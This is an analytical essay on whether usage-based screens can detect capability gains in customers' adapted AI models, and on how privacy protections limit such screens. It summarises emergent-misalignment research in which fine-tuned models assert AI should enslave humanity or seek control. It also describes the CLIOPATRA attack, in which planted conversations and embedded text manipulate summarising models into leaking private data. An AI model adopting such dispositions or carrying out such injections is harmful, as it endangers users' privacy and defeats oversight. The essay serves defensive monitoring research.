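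For cyber, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking-contest challenges, in which a solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Its score on harder challenges outside its training set rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed any task without hints. The original model never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers think cyber training added little because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent.

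According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached the "High" threshold in either domain. A provider looking only at biology scores would have seen a large gain, but much of it came from the model being more willing to answer.

Cyber training had a much larger effect on a weaker model. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 486 records of other models solving hacking challenges. All three improved, and the largest went from solving 22.0% of the test challenges to 31.9%. Wallace and colleagues had also trained on a stronger model's successful runs, without much effect, so the starting model probably explains the difference. A tenant that adapts one of the best current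 models may gain less from the same data than one that adapts an older or smaller model.

Other experiments add memory or skills without changing the model's weights. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system that compares eight attempts at the same task, stores a lesson, and records when the lesson applies. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on the same tasks, with and without skills written in advance. Xue and colleagues rewrote five security skills using software flaws that the original versions had missed, then compared the old and new versions on 100 Linux kernel flaws not used in the rewriting.

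| Experiment | What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Fine-tuning on solved challenges | Three sets of hacking challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| He and colleagues | Long-term memory | Exploiting flaws in real software (BountyBench) | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| He and colleagues | Long-term memory | Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 22.6% | 31.5% |
| Xue and colleagues | Rewritten skills | Unseen flaws in the Linux kernel | 6.05% | 11.20% |
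| Li and colleagues | Prepared skills | Seven cyber tasks | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Prepared skills | 14 natural-science tasks | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Memory from repeated attempts | Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 64.2% | 72.9% |
| Song and colleagues | Memory from repeated attempts | Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the gains on websites and software bugs, so a strong model can still benefit from memory. But these gains depend on good material. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before starting, all three systems tested did worse than with no skills, by 8 to 12 percentage points. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed wrong instructions.

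More experience can also make an agent worse. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a long series of coding tasks with two older memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Both helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse than it had with no memory, both on tasks from the start of the series and on new ones. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank had stored 665 entries and Hippo only 83. The researchers suggest that useful lessons got lost among new entries and that the agent kept retrieving the wrong ones. An agent that does a lot of cyber work for one tenant may therefore be less capable than another tenant's agent that does only a little.

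Adaptation raises capability often enough to support the second premise in cyber and coding, where most of these experiments took place. The evidence for hazardous biology is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether AI gives people practical help with biological weapons. One recent study found substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, while earlier studies found little or none. A higher score on a biology test may also not amount to a material gain, and a rise of a few points may not be enough to change a safety decision.

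### Changes outside the training domain

Training in one domain can also change a model's behaviour well outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became *misaligned* (acted against its developers' intentions) on questions unrelated to code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model asserting that AI should enslave humanity. A screen that detected only programming would give no reason to check for such behaviour.

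The topic of the training data isn't enough to tell whether a model will become broadly misaligned. When Betley and colleagues repeated the training with the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). A topical classifier would give both datasets the same label. The 2026 study also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. A tenant whose data is spread this way might not have a large enough share in any one domain to be flagged.

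These experiments measure behaviour, and a model that gives malicious answers has not necessarily become better at biology or hacking. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports capability separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

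The findings therefore don't refute the claim that adaptation raises capability in its own domain, but they limit what a usage screen can cover. A coding agent could become misaligned without any change in what its tenant asks about. The provider would need to test the behaviour of fine-tuned instances whatever their usage domain, and to use many test questions, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as uneven across questions. Small changes may be noise, since a rise in the rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is only five more in a thousand.

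Skills learned in one domain can also help in another. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested coding agents on six benchmarks, each time using memories only from the other five. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 52.3% to 56.0% on average, and from 66.7% to 75.0% on machine-learning research tasks. General lessons, such as how to check a solution, helped more than detailed records of past work.

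A tenant could therefore gain ability in AI research from ordinary programming, without any sessions on machine learning, but the evidence for this is weak. All the published scores on the research tasks are multiples of one-twelfth, so the rise may come from solving one more task. A second model improved by the same amount, and a third did not improve.

### Whether the shift appears in time

Some gains build up slowly. When He and colleagues started their security agent with an empty memory, its success rate rose gradually over a long series of tasks, approaching that of a version given expert lessons at the start. In the study by Zhuo and colleagues, the largest model's score rose almost in proportion to the number of training examples. If a tenant's instance improves this gradually through use, a cumulative-sum test can flag the gain while it is still small.

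Other gains in capability come almost at once. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested security agents that revised themselves after failed attempts, with at most 16 runs at each target. On average, these agents solved 13.6 percentage points more targets than the original agent did in 16 runs. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of stored experience comes from a relatively small initial memory, and that further additions help less and less.

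In an example from Song and colleagues, an agent made eight attempts to create a project on a code-hosting site and add two members to it. Only one attempt succeeded, but the agent stored a lesson drawn from all eight. With that lesson, it succeeded in every attempt at four similar tasks, which it had always failed without memory.

The screen is more likely to flag a burst of this kind at a small tenant than at a large one. Suppose a tenant with 2,000 conversations a week, 1% of them about cyber, adds 16 cyber sessions in one week. If the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the expected number of cyber labels rises from about 58 to 72. That increase is less than two standard deviations, so the screen probably wouldn't flag it. At a tenant with 200 conversations a week, the same 16 sessions would raise the expected number from about 6 to 20, which is more than enough for a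 flag. Even then, the flag would come at the end of the week, after the agent had improved.

A late flag may still be useful. Fan and colleagues' agents revise themselves for one target at a time, so a quick gain may not help with the next target. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help to an attacker takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so building a serious attack can also take longer than learning a technique. If the gain lasts, a full test can find it weeks later and the provider can add safeguards, although the provider cannot undo what the instance has already done. If the gain fades, as it did with the two older memory systems, a late test may correctly find no gain.

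The third premise is therefore weakest for imported skills and for large tenants with bursts of unusual work. A provider worried about those cases would need to react to changes in the instance itself, without waiting for a pattern in its use.

### When use and capability come apart

The translation agency that took on virology journals has a high share of biology conversations, but its model instance is unmodified. Every conversation starts from the same state, no matter how many came before it, so a flag on the agency is a false positive for a gain in capability, even if every biology label is correct.

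A provider can remove many false flags by first checking whether a tenant has adapted the model. Suppose 6,000 of a provider's 10,000 tenants use the base model with nothing added. If the screen wrongly flags 5% of tenants without capability gains, those 6,000 produce 300 false flags, and checking their settings would remove them all. The provider must also check the contents of requests, because a tenant can keep its memory or documents on its own servers and add the text to each request.

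The software company that connected its instance to a debugger presents the opposite problem, because its capability rose while its topic stayed the same. Zhuo and colleagues measured a similar effect by giving models the same 658 hacking challenges with and without published solution guides, from which they had removed the final answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2% without the guides and 46.4% with them, although only about 23% of the challenges had a matching guide. The topic and task were identical in both conditions. A guide to the exact problem helps more than most documents a tenant might add, so the gain from other documents would usually be smaller.

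The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI tools trained on biological or chemical data that can design new biological entities. A vaccine company that connected its adapted model to one of these tools might keep asking the same kinds of questions about virology but get much better answers.

Better topic labels would not catch these cases. The provider could instead flag a deployment whenever the customer makes certain additions, including fine-tuning jobs, tools, skills and document stores. Most of these additions will be harmless, and a busy software company might make several a week. A new debugger deserves more attention at a company that looks for security flaws than at one that runs a booking website, and the provider can use usage records to distinguish the two.

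### Usage as a measure of exposure

Usage data can help even if it provides no evidence about capability. An instance causes harm only if it has a dangerous ability and someone or something uses that ability. Usage measures the tenant's *exposure*, the amount of work in a hazardous domain that depends on the instance. If a gain in virology is equally likely at a vaccine company with 1,000 virology requests a month and a brewery with ten, the provider has good reason to test the vaccine company's instance first. Usage also indicates which full test to run, since there is little point in paying for a cyber test on an instance used only for vaccine work.

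However, exposure is a poor measure of how harmful each request could be. A thousand legitimate requests from a vaccine company may pose less risk than one from a person who has stolen an employee's password. Exposure can also change faster than the provider can test. An instance that has become more capable in biology has zero exposure until someone asks it a biology question, and that person may need only one good answer. The argument is weaker still for autonomy, because an agent that evades human control may do so during routine work that nobody would call hazardous.

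If the provider ranked tenants by exposure alone, it would also retest the same specialists every month, including those whose instances have not changed. It makes more sense to multiply exposure by the chance of a gain. Suppose one tenant has 1,000 cyber sessions a month and a 1% chance of a gain, and another has 50 sessions but has just installed a library of security skills, which puts its chance at 30%. The first scores 10 and the second 15, so the provider would test the second one first.

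This is a defensible way to set priorities, but it is a different claim from the fourth premise. A provider that chooses tenants by exposure cannot conclude that the tenants it left out have few capability gains. It has to test for gains to find out how they are distributed.

### What the screen would find across all tenants

Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 tenants have a material capability gain. The screen flags 70% of them, a more cautious assumption than the 80% used earlier, and wrongly flags 5% of the other tenants.

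| | Material gain | No material gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 12% of the flagged tenants have a gain in capability, compared with 0.3% of the others, so a flagged tenant is about 39 times as likely to have one. If the provider ignored the 6,000 tenants with unmodified instances, it would keep all 70 correct flags but have only 195 false ones, and precision would rise from 12% to 26%.

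The screen can reach a sensitivity of 70% only if most gains in capability come with a visible change in use. Suppose it catches 90% of the gains that do, and catches the rest only by chance, at the 5% rate at which it flags everyone else. About three-quarters of all gains would then have to come with a visible change for the screen to catch 70% overall. If only 50 out of 100 did, it would catch 45 of those and two or three of the others, for a sensitivity of about 48%. Nobody has published a figure for the real proportion, and it could fall quickly if tenants mostly adapt by installing skills that other people have written.

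### Why testing only the flagged tenants hides the misses

Suppose the provider runs a full test on all 565 flagged tenants and finds that 70 have gained capability. This doesn't show that the screen works, because if 12% of all tenants had gains, a random sample of 565 would also include about 70 of them. In that case, around 1,170 unflagged tenants would have gains that the provider didn't know about.

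Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when the decision to run the definitive test depends on the result of an initial one. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, the typical example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommend a biopsy, which can confirm cancer, only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they have little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

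According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the bias from leaving out people who never had the definitive test makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. If the provider tested only flagged tenants, it would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because every tenant it knew to have a gain would have been flagged. It would calculate a specificity of 0%, because every tenant it knew to have no gain would also have been flagged.

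Verification bias remains common in medicine. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found it to be the most frequent source of bias in the studies covered. Doctors usually confirmed the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed. The review concludes that AI models trained and tested on those patients probably look better than they are.

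A provider can make the same mistake when it improves its screen. If it adjusts the rules using only the results from flagged tenants, it may learn to discard false flags and so raise precision, but it won't learn about capability gains that look unlike the ones it already catches.

### What an audit sample can establish

The provider can address this by auditing a random sample of unflagged tenants. Testing 300 of them would cost $2.85 million at the PaperBench price. If 30 of the 9,435 unflagged tenants had gains, the sample would include about one of them on average. If gains were as common among unflagged tenants as among flagged ones, it would include about 37. An audit of this size can therefore show whether gains are more common among flagged tenants, which is all the fourth premise requires.

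The provider must weight the audit results before combining them with the results from flagged tenants. Suppose the audit finds one gain. Adding the two sets of results without weights gives a sensitivity of 70 out of 71, or 99%, and a specificity of 299 out of 794, or 38%. But the audit tested only 300 of the 9,435 unflagged tenants, so each audited tenant represents about 31 of them, and the one gain represents about 31 missed gains. With this weighting, sensitivity is about 69% and specificity is 95%, close to the true values.

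The corrected figure depends heavily on luck. The estimated sensitivity would have been 100% if the audit had found no gains and 53% if it had found two. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a widely used correction of this type for medical tests. But such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as the title of the PSA study says, and a good screen would produce few.

An audit that finds nothing is also easy to misread. With 30 missed gains among the unflagged tenants, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 38% of the time. To find the largest number of misses compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, the provider looks for the rate *p* at which an empty sample would have a probability of only 5%:

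(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 0.99%, or about 94 of the 9,435 tenants. The screen might therefore have missed anywhere from 0 to about 94 gains. It found 70, so missing 94 would put its sensitivity at 43%.

Larger samples narrow the range slowly. To show that there were no more than 30 misses, the provider would need about 940 tests, none of them showing a gain. These would cost $8.9 million, more than the $5.4 million for testing every flagged tenant. A provider that ran one audit test a week would take nearly six years to reach 300, and by then the base model and many of the instances would have changed.

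The provider can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing more tenants from the groups where it expects misses. Suppose 1,000 unflagged tenants have recently added a tool, a skill or fine-tuning, and 20 of the 30 missed gains are among them. If the provider tests 200 of these tenants, chosen at random, it will find about four gains. Each tested tenant represents five in the group, so finding four gains gives an estimate of 20 for the group.

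That leaves 100 tests for the other 8,435 unflagged tenants. Even if none of these tests finds a gain, about 249 of these tenants could still have one. The provider therefore learns more about the kind of miss it expects and less about any other kind, so it should keep some purely random tests.

Flagged and audited tenants also need the same full test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

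A provider might run an expensive test eight times on flagged tenants' models but give audited tenants' models only one short run. Agents given too few tokens fail tasks they could otherwise complete, so the short run would miss real gains in capability, and the provider would underestimate how many the screen had missed. Ideally, the staff who run the tests would not know which tenants had been flagged. The audit also has to draw on all the provider's tenants, including any whose conversations the provider cannot see.

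### Whether anyone has tested the screen

No published study appears to have tested a usage-based screen against measured capability in this way, though some work comes close. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor their models by capability, combining results from tasks that rely on the same ability, such as summarising, to reveal a shared weakness. But the monitoring is meant to detect declining performance, and does not use a shift in topics to predict a gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* creates drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all, and checks whether a test of behaviour can detect it. A study of the usage screen could use the same design, with gains in capability in place of harmful advice.

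The memory experiments by He et al. already contain most of what such a study would need: a series of security tasks, a memory that grew from them, and a score that changed as the memory grew. Researchers could give many copies of an agent different mixtures of biology, cyber and office work, label the sessions by topic with a classifier, and run the same capability tests on each copy before and after the work. They could then check whether the copies with the largest shifts in use had gained the most capability.

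Researchers could use laboratory copies of adapted models to measure how closely use and capability are linked when an agent learns from its own work. But capability can also rise without a change in use when customers install skills, connect new tools or buy training data, and laboratory copies cannot show how often real customers do this. Only a provider can measure how many gains occur this way, by running full capability tests on a random sample of its customers' models.

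## What privacy protection guarantees and what it hides

A tenant screen has to reveal what one customer is doing with its model. When AI companies analyse conversations for research, they design their systems to prevent that. Most rely on *layered protection*, which combines imperfect safeguards, such as removing names and deleting small groups, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. A few offer a *formal guarantee*, a mathematical limit on how much the results can depend on any one conversation, person or customer. A provider that needs more detail can switch off a layer but not a formal guarantee, and a guarantee that covered whole tenants would make flags on tenants almost useless.

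### Redaction, minimum sizes and automated audits

Clio's research runs protect privacy in four layers: instructions to the summarising model to leave out private information, minimum cluster sizes, similar instructions to the model that names the clusters, and a final automated audit of the names and descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 employees, so the definition covers small tenants as well as individuals.

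The privacy layers were tested on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by scoring the output of each stage from 1 to 5 for privacy. The amount of private information fell as the data passed through the stages, and none of the final clusters contained any. An empirical test was used because formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that writes detailed descriptions in ordinary language. The audit is good evidence about accidental leaks, but it did not test deliberate attempts to cause them.

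In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured accidental leaks with *canaries*, invented strings such as email addresses that can appear in the output only if they leak. Mehta planted them in 3,000 artificial conversations and summarised each cluster of conversations by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. After Mehta deleted clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number or canary, no canaries remained.

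Some of the redaction patterns were written to match the canaries, which weakens the second result. Mehta also applied both defences together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Pattern matching would miss a description such as "the only virologist at a brewery in Leeds", and 25 conversations could all come from one account. The defences also reduced the published clusters from 54 to 32. The simplest precaution is not to quote users at all, and a screen that outputs only counts for a few fixed domains can't leak any text.

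Counts can still reveal withheld information. Anthropic describes a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps to identify someone.

### An attack on the layers

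*CLIOPATRA* tested what happens when someone deliberately tries to cause a leak. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat plus an artificial medical conversation as the target, and repeated this for 100 targets. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's disease.

The attacker adds invented conversations that resemble the target's. If Clio groups them together, the cluster passes the minimum size even though it contains only one real person. The attacker also uses text in the invented conversations to manipulate the models that write the summaries, so the final description reveals the target's disease.

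When open Qwen models ran the system, the attack named a disease for 65 of the 100 targets and was right about 64. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions, it named a disease for 17 targets and was right every time. If the attacker guessed whenever the attack named no disease, the success rate with Claude models was 34%, or 39% when another model helped to interpret the summaries. Guessing from the known facts alone succeeded 22% of the time.

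The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it recovered the disease for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Anthropic's studies with outside researchers used about 250,000 conversations each, so the rate there would probably be lower still. But an attacker can be confident about the few targets whose disease does leak.

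When the researchers gave Clio's automated auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. It gave the best possible privacy score to more than half, often because they contained no names or addresses. But age, gender and symptoms can together identify someone, even if each looks harmless alone.

The method also worked on business secrets. An attacker who knew a company's name and the type of app recovered its secret access key in 56 of 100 artificial coding conversations. In these conversations, the user asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which made the attack easier. Even so, a provider can't assume that only personal information is at risk.

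### The 2026 audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which commented on how feasible it was and acknowledged the overall risk. The company said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to the system. The researchers doubt these measures are enough without a formal guarantee.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside audit. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers, a document describing the risks to test for, and $1,000 in Claude credits. After two weeks, the specialists had not identified any users, but they had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make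 descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

Anthropic considered whether an attacker could plant conversations and concluded that this was possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample from a very large amount of traffic, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

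*CLIOPATRA* objects that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and have a reason to plant conversations. The paper argues that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on it being impractical to insert a very large number of conversations, possibly millions. It cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors already do this.

The Imperial team audited finished clusters, so its result doesn't show how the system would respond to planted conversations. The attack succeeded on much smaller datasets than Anthropic uses, which leaves open how often it would work on real traffic. An audit that planted conversations in a full-sized run would help answer both questions.

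For a tenant screen, the open-source finding may matter more. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a private tool could be exposed in the same way, because many unrelated users would have to use it and the pilot included no business customers. A tenant screen would analyse business customers one at a time, so descriptions could easily repeat phrases from a company's internal software. But only the provider's staff would see those descriptions, so an outside attacker would need a leak or an accomplice. A tenant could also plant text to make its own hazardous work look ordinary in the summaries.

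### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* is the standard formal guarantee. It works by adding randomness to the results, so that nobody can tell with confidence whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition. Let M be the procedure that produces the results, x and x′ two datasets that differ by one record, and E any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such datasets and results:

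Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. The number ε (epsilon) sets that limit. If ε is 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.1. The maximum factor is about 2.7 if ε is 1, and about 148 if ε is 5. The number δ (delta) allows for a small probability, such as one in 100,000, that the limit fails.

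Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular conversation is in the dataset. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, seeing the results can raise that estimate to 23% at most. This holds whatever else the person knows, even if they planted all the other conversations.

For a count, the procedure can add a random integer, with each step away from zero less likely than the last by a factor of e^ε. One record changes the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published count by at most that factor.

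Exact statistics offer no such protection. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Google system that uses a percentile to decide how much noise to add. Suppose an attacker knows that Alice belongs to either one group or two, and adds 82 fake people with one group and 17 with two. When all 100 people are sorted by number of groups, Alice is 83rd, so the 83rd percentile is her number. A rule requiring at least 50 people would not prevent this, because the fake people count toward the minimum. Google's system therefore adds noise to the percentile as well.

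Once a screen's results are private, further analysis of them is private too, as long as it doesn't go back to the original data. But each new release from the same data weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so two releases with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2.

### Private clusters

Urania applies differential privacy to a simplified version of Clio:

1. A model summarises each conversation and converts the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
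2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps the assignments secret.
3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that then fall below a minimum.
4. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
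5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The last model receives no conversations, so it can't repeat an email address or a disease that isn't on the keyword list. The guarantee doesn't depend on any model following instructions.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of conversations and measured how many of the topics found by the version without privacy protection it also found. Each ε value below is the sum of the settings for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

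| Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The remaining descriptions were no worse than the originals, and a model comparing the two preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. But Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Unusual topics are likely to be among them, since they have the fewest conversations to form a cluster.

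Even the strongest setting, an ε of 5, is weak by the definition because it allows probabilities to change by a factor of 148. Urania also protects individual conversations rather than people, so someone who has had many conversations gets less protection. It still reduced the damage from planted conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*'s attack on a version with an ε of 25, 15% to 51% of the diseases named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, the figure was 58% to 100%.

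Google has continued to develop these methods. A study of AI image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), presents Urania as its method for analysing text prompts. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that builds tables of categories to suit questions chosen in advance. The paper compares several private methods, including SHIP, by how many factual questions about WildChat a model could answer from their output. At an ε of 1, the model answered 6% correctly from Urania's clusters, 45% from private counts of topics found in the data, and 63% from SHIP's output. The comparison favours SHIP, since the questions and reference answers fit its format. SHIP did worse on WildChat at an ε of 5 than at 1, so small differences between scores probably mean little.

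Private methods find it hard to discover rare categories, so SHIP has a model suggest additional ones from general knowledge. This idea would be useful for a screen because a provider looking for biology and cyber already knows those categories and doesn't need to discover them. But even at an ε of 10, SHIP failed to recover the longer paths that conversations took from one topic to another, because few conversations followed the same path. A tenant's gradual move from brewing to virology could disappear for the same reason.

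### Private counts in secure hardware

Urania limits what the published results reveal, but somebody still has to store and process the conversations. Google's other approach protects this step with a secure enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as a protected part of the processor and memory. Even the operator of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read what is inside. Cheu and colleagues describe the process:

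1. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it.
2. A service inside an enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to programs on that list, which must also run in enclaves.
3. A small language model reads each upload and assigns it to a topic.
4. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, counts the topics and adds noise.
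5. Google receives only the noisy counts.

The software is open source and a public log records which versions are in use, so outsiders can check that the programs handling the data match the published code. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through *side channels*, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run.

Google uses the system in Recorder, a voice-recording app, to learn whether people record meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) report an ε of 1 per user for the published chart and say that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that person's answer. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload rather than each user, so the guarantee covers a user only if developers schedule uploads carefully. Google was working on a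 version that would group each user's uploads automatically.

### What a screen loses

In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon illustrates the Recorder system with three topics. The system publishes the counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds the count for "alien encounter" because that topic is too rare. Losing rare topics matters little for research into how people use an app, but in a screen for hazardous use, a rare topic at a single customer may be the most important result.

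Minimum cluster sizes have the same effect. Anthropic plans to raise them, which would make research results safer for users but less useful for finding unusual tenants. Clio's safety runs keep small clusters and also skip the automated audit.

No adjustment to the anonymity rules would remove the conflict between anonymity and screening tenants. Anthropic judges its research releases by three criteria from draft European guidelines: the data should not isolate one person's record, link to other information about that person, or support a specific conclusion about them. A flag is designed to do all three to a tenant. Screening also requires following the same tenants over time. Anthropic relies on using a new random sample for each study, which makes results hard to combine, and says it would reconsider its approach before following the same users over time.

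Differential privacy makes the conflict precise. What it costs depends on what counts as one record:

| Protected unit | What stays uncertain | Effect on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Whether one conversation took place | Small for busy tenants |
| User | Whether one person used the model for biology | Large tenants visible, small ones mostly hidden |
| Tenant | Whether a company's use has changed | Flags little better than chance |

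#### Protecting whole tenants

Suppose the provider promises each tenant an ε of 1. The natural comparison is between two datasets that are identical except for one tenant's records, known as the *replace-one* definition. In one dataset a brewery asks about recipes, and in the other it asks about viruses. If δ is small enough to ignore, the definition requires:

Pr[flag if drifting] ≤ e × Pr[flag if unchanged]

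If the screen flags 5% of unchanged tenants, it can flag at most 2.718 × 5%, or 13.6%, of drifting ones. This limit applies to any procedure that satisfies the definition, so a better classifier or a longer baseline can't raise it.

At the invented provider, 100 of the 10,000 tenants have a material capability gain. Even if all 100 showed an obvious shift in use, the screen would catch no more than about 14 of them while wrongly flagging 495 other tenants. Choosing 5% of tenants at random would catch about five. To catch 80 of the 100 with the same number of false flags, the provider would need an ε of at least 2.8, and that would cover only one round of screening.

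Urania's add-or-remove definition is less strict, because replacing a tenant's records takes two steps, removing the old ones and adding the new ones. The limit is then e² × 5%, or about 37%. A screen with that limit would be poor but usable, and tenants would have correspondingly less protection.

#### Protecting users

If the protected unit is a user, the provider can count how many of a tenant's users ask about biology and add noise to that number. With an ε of 0.5, and each user counted at most once, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 users. The provider could easily see a rise from 200 biology users to 600, but could not reliably detect a rise from 2 to 6. A tenant with two biology users would appear to have at least six about 8% of the time. To keep such false flags below 1%, the provider would have to flag only tenants with a noisy count of 11 or more, and would then flag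 a tenant with six biology users about 5% of the time.

Small tenants have too few conversations for reliable statistics, and the noise added for privacy makes those statistics even less reliable. A tenant with only one user can't be screened at all without revealing what that person does.

Counting users also hides how much each one does. A company might run 10,000 agent sessions a week through a single automated account. If those sessions moved from accounting to virology, the count of biology users would rise by only one. Adapted instances often run through such accounts, so user-level protection could hide some of the tenants most important to monitor.

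The figures above are for one domain in one week. If a user can count toward biology, cyber and autonomy, the provider has to divide the ε of 0.5 among three counts, and the noise in each rises to about 8.5 users. If the provider publishes a weekly count for a year, each with an ε of 0.5, the total ε could reach 26, which gives a regular user hardly any protection. Spreading an ε of 0.5 over the whole year would raise the noise in each weekly count for one domain to about 147 users. Even the rise from 200 to 600 might then take several weeks to confirm.

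#### Protecting conversations

Protecting single conversations weakens the screen much less. In the earlier example, a tenant's true biology share rose from 1% to 4%. With 2,000 conversations, noise at an ε of 0.5 reduces the apparent change from 7.1 standard deviations to 6.6. With 200 conversations, the apparent change falls from 2.2 to 1.4. But if a researcher has 30 conversations about one project, their combined ε could reach 15, so the project itself has little protection.

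### Whether a company's research direction is private

A flag can reveal valuable information about a company even if it identifies no individual. If a pharmaceutical company's use of a model moves from cancer to virology, anyone who sees the record may learn of a new research programme before investors or competitors do. Anthropic includes this kind of disclosure among the harms its research releases should prevent, and gives a company's unannounced product plans as an example. It classifies the harm under commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy.

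Although the provider already processes the conversations, a flag that sums up a company's direction in one line is much easier to read, search and pass on than thousands of transcripts. Some providers also develop products that compete with their customers'. An employee who would never read a customer's conversations might see a list of flags in an ordinary meeting.

A flag arguably becomes harmful only when it reaches people who don't need it to arrange a test, or when the provider uses it for something else. Treating any such disclosure as unacceptable would rule out tenant screening altogether, along with much of the misuse monitoring that providers already do, which links results to individual accounts.

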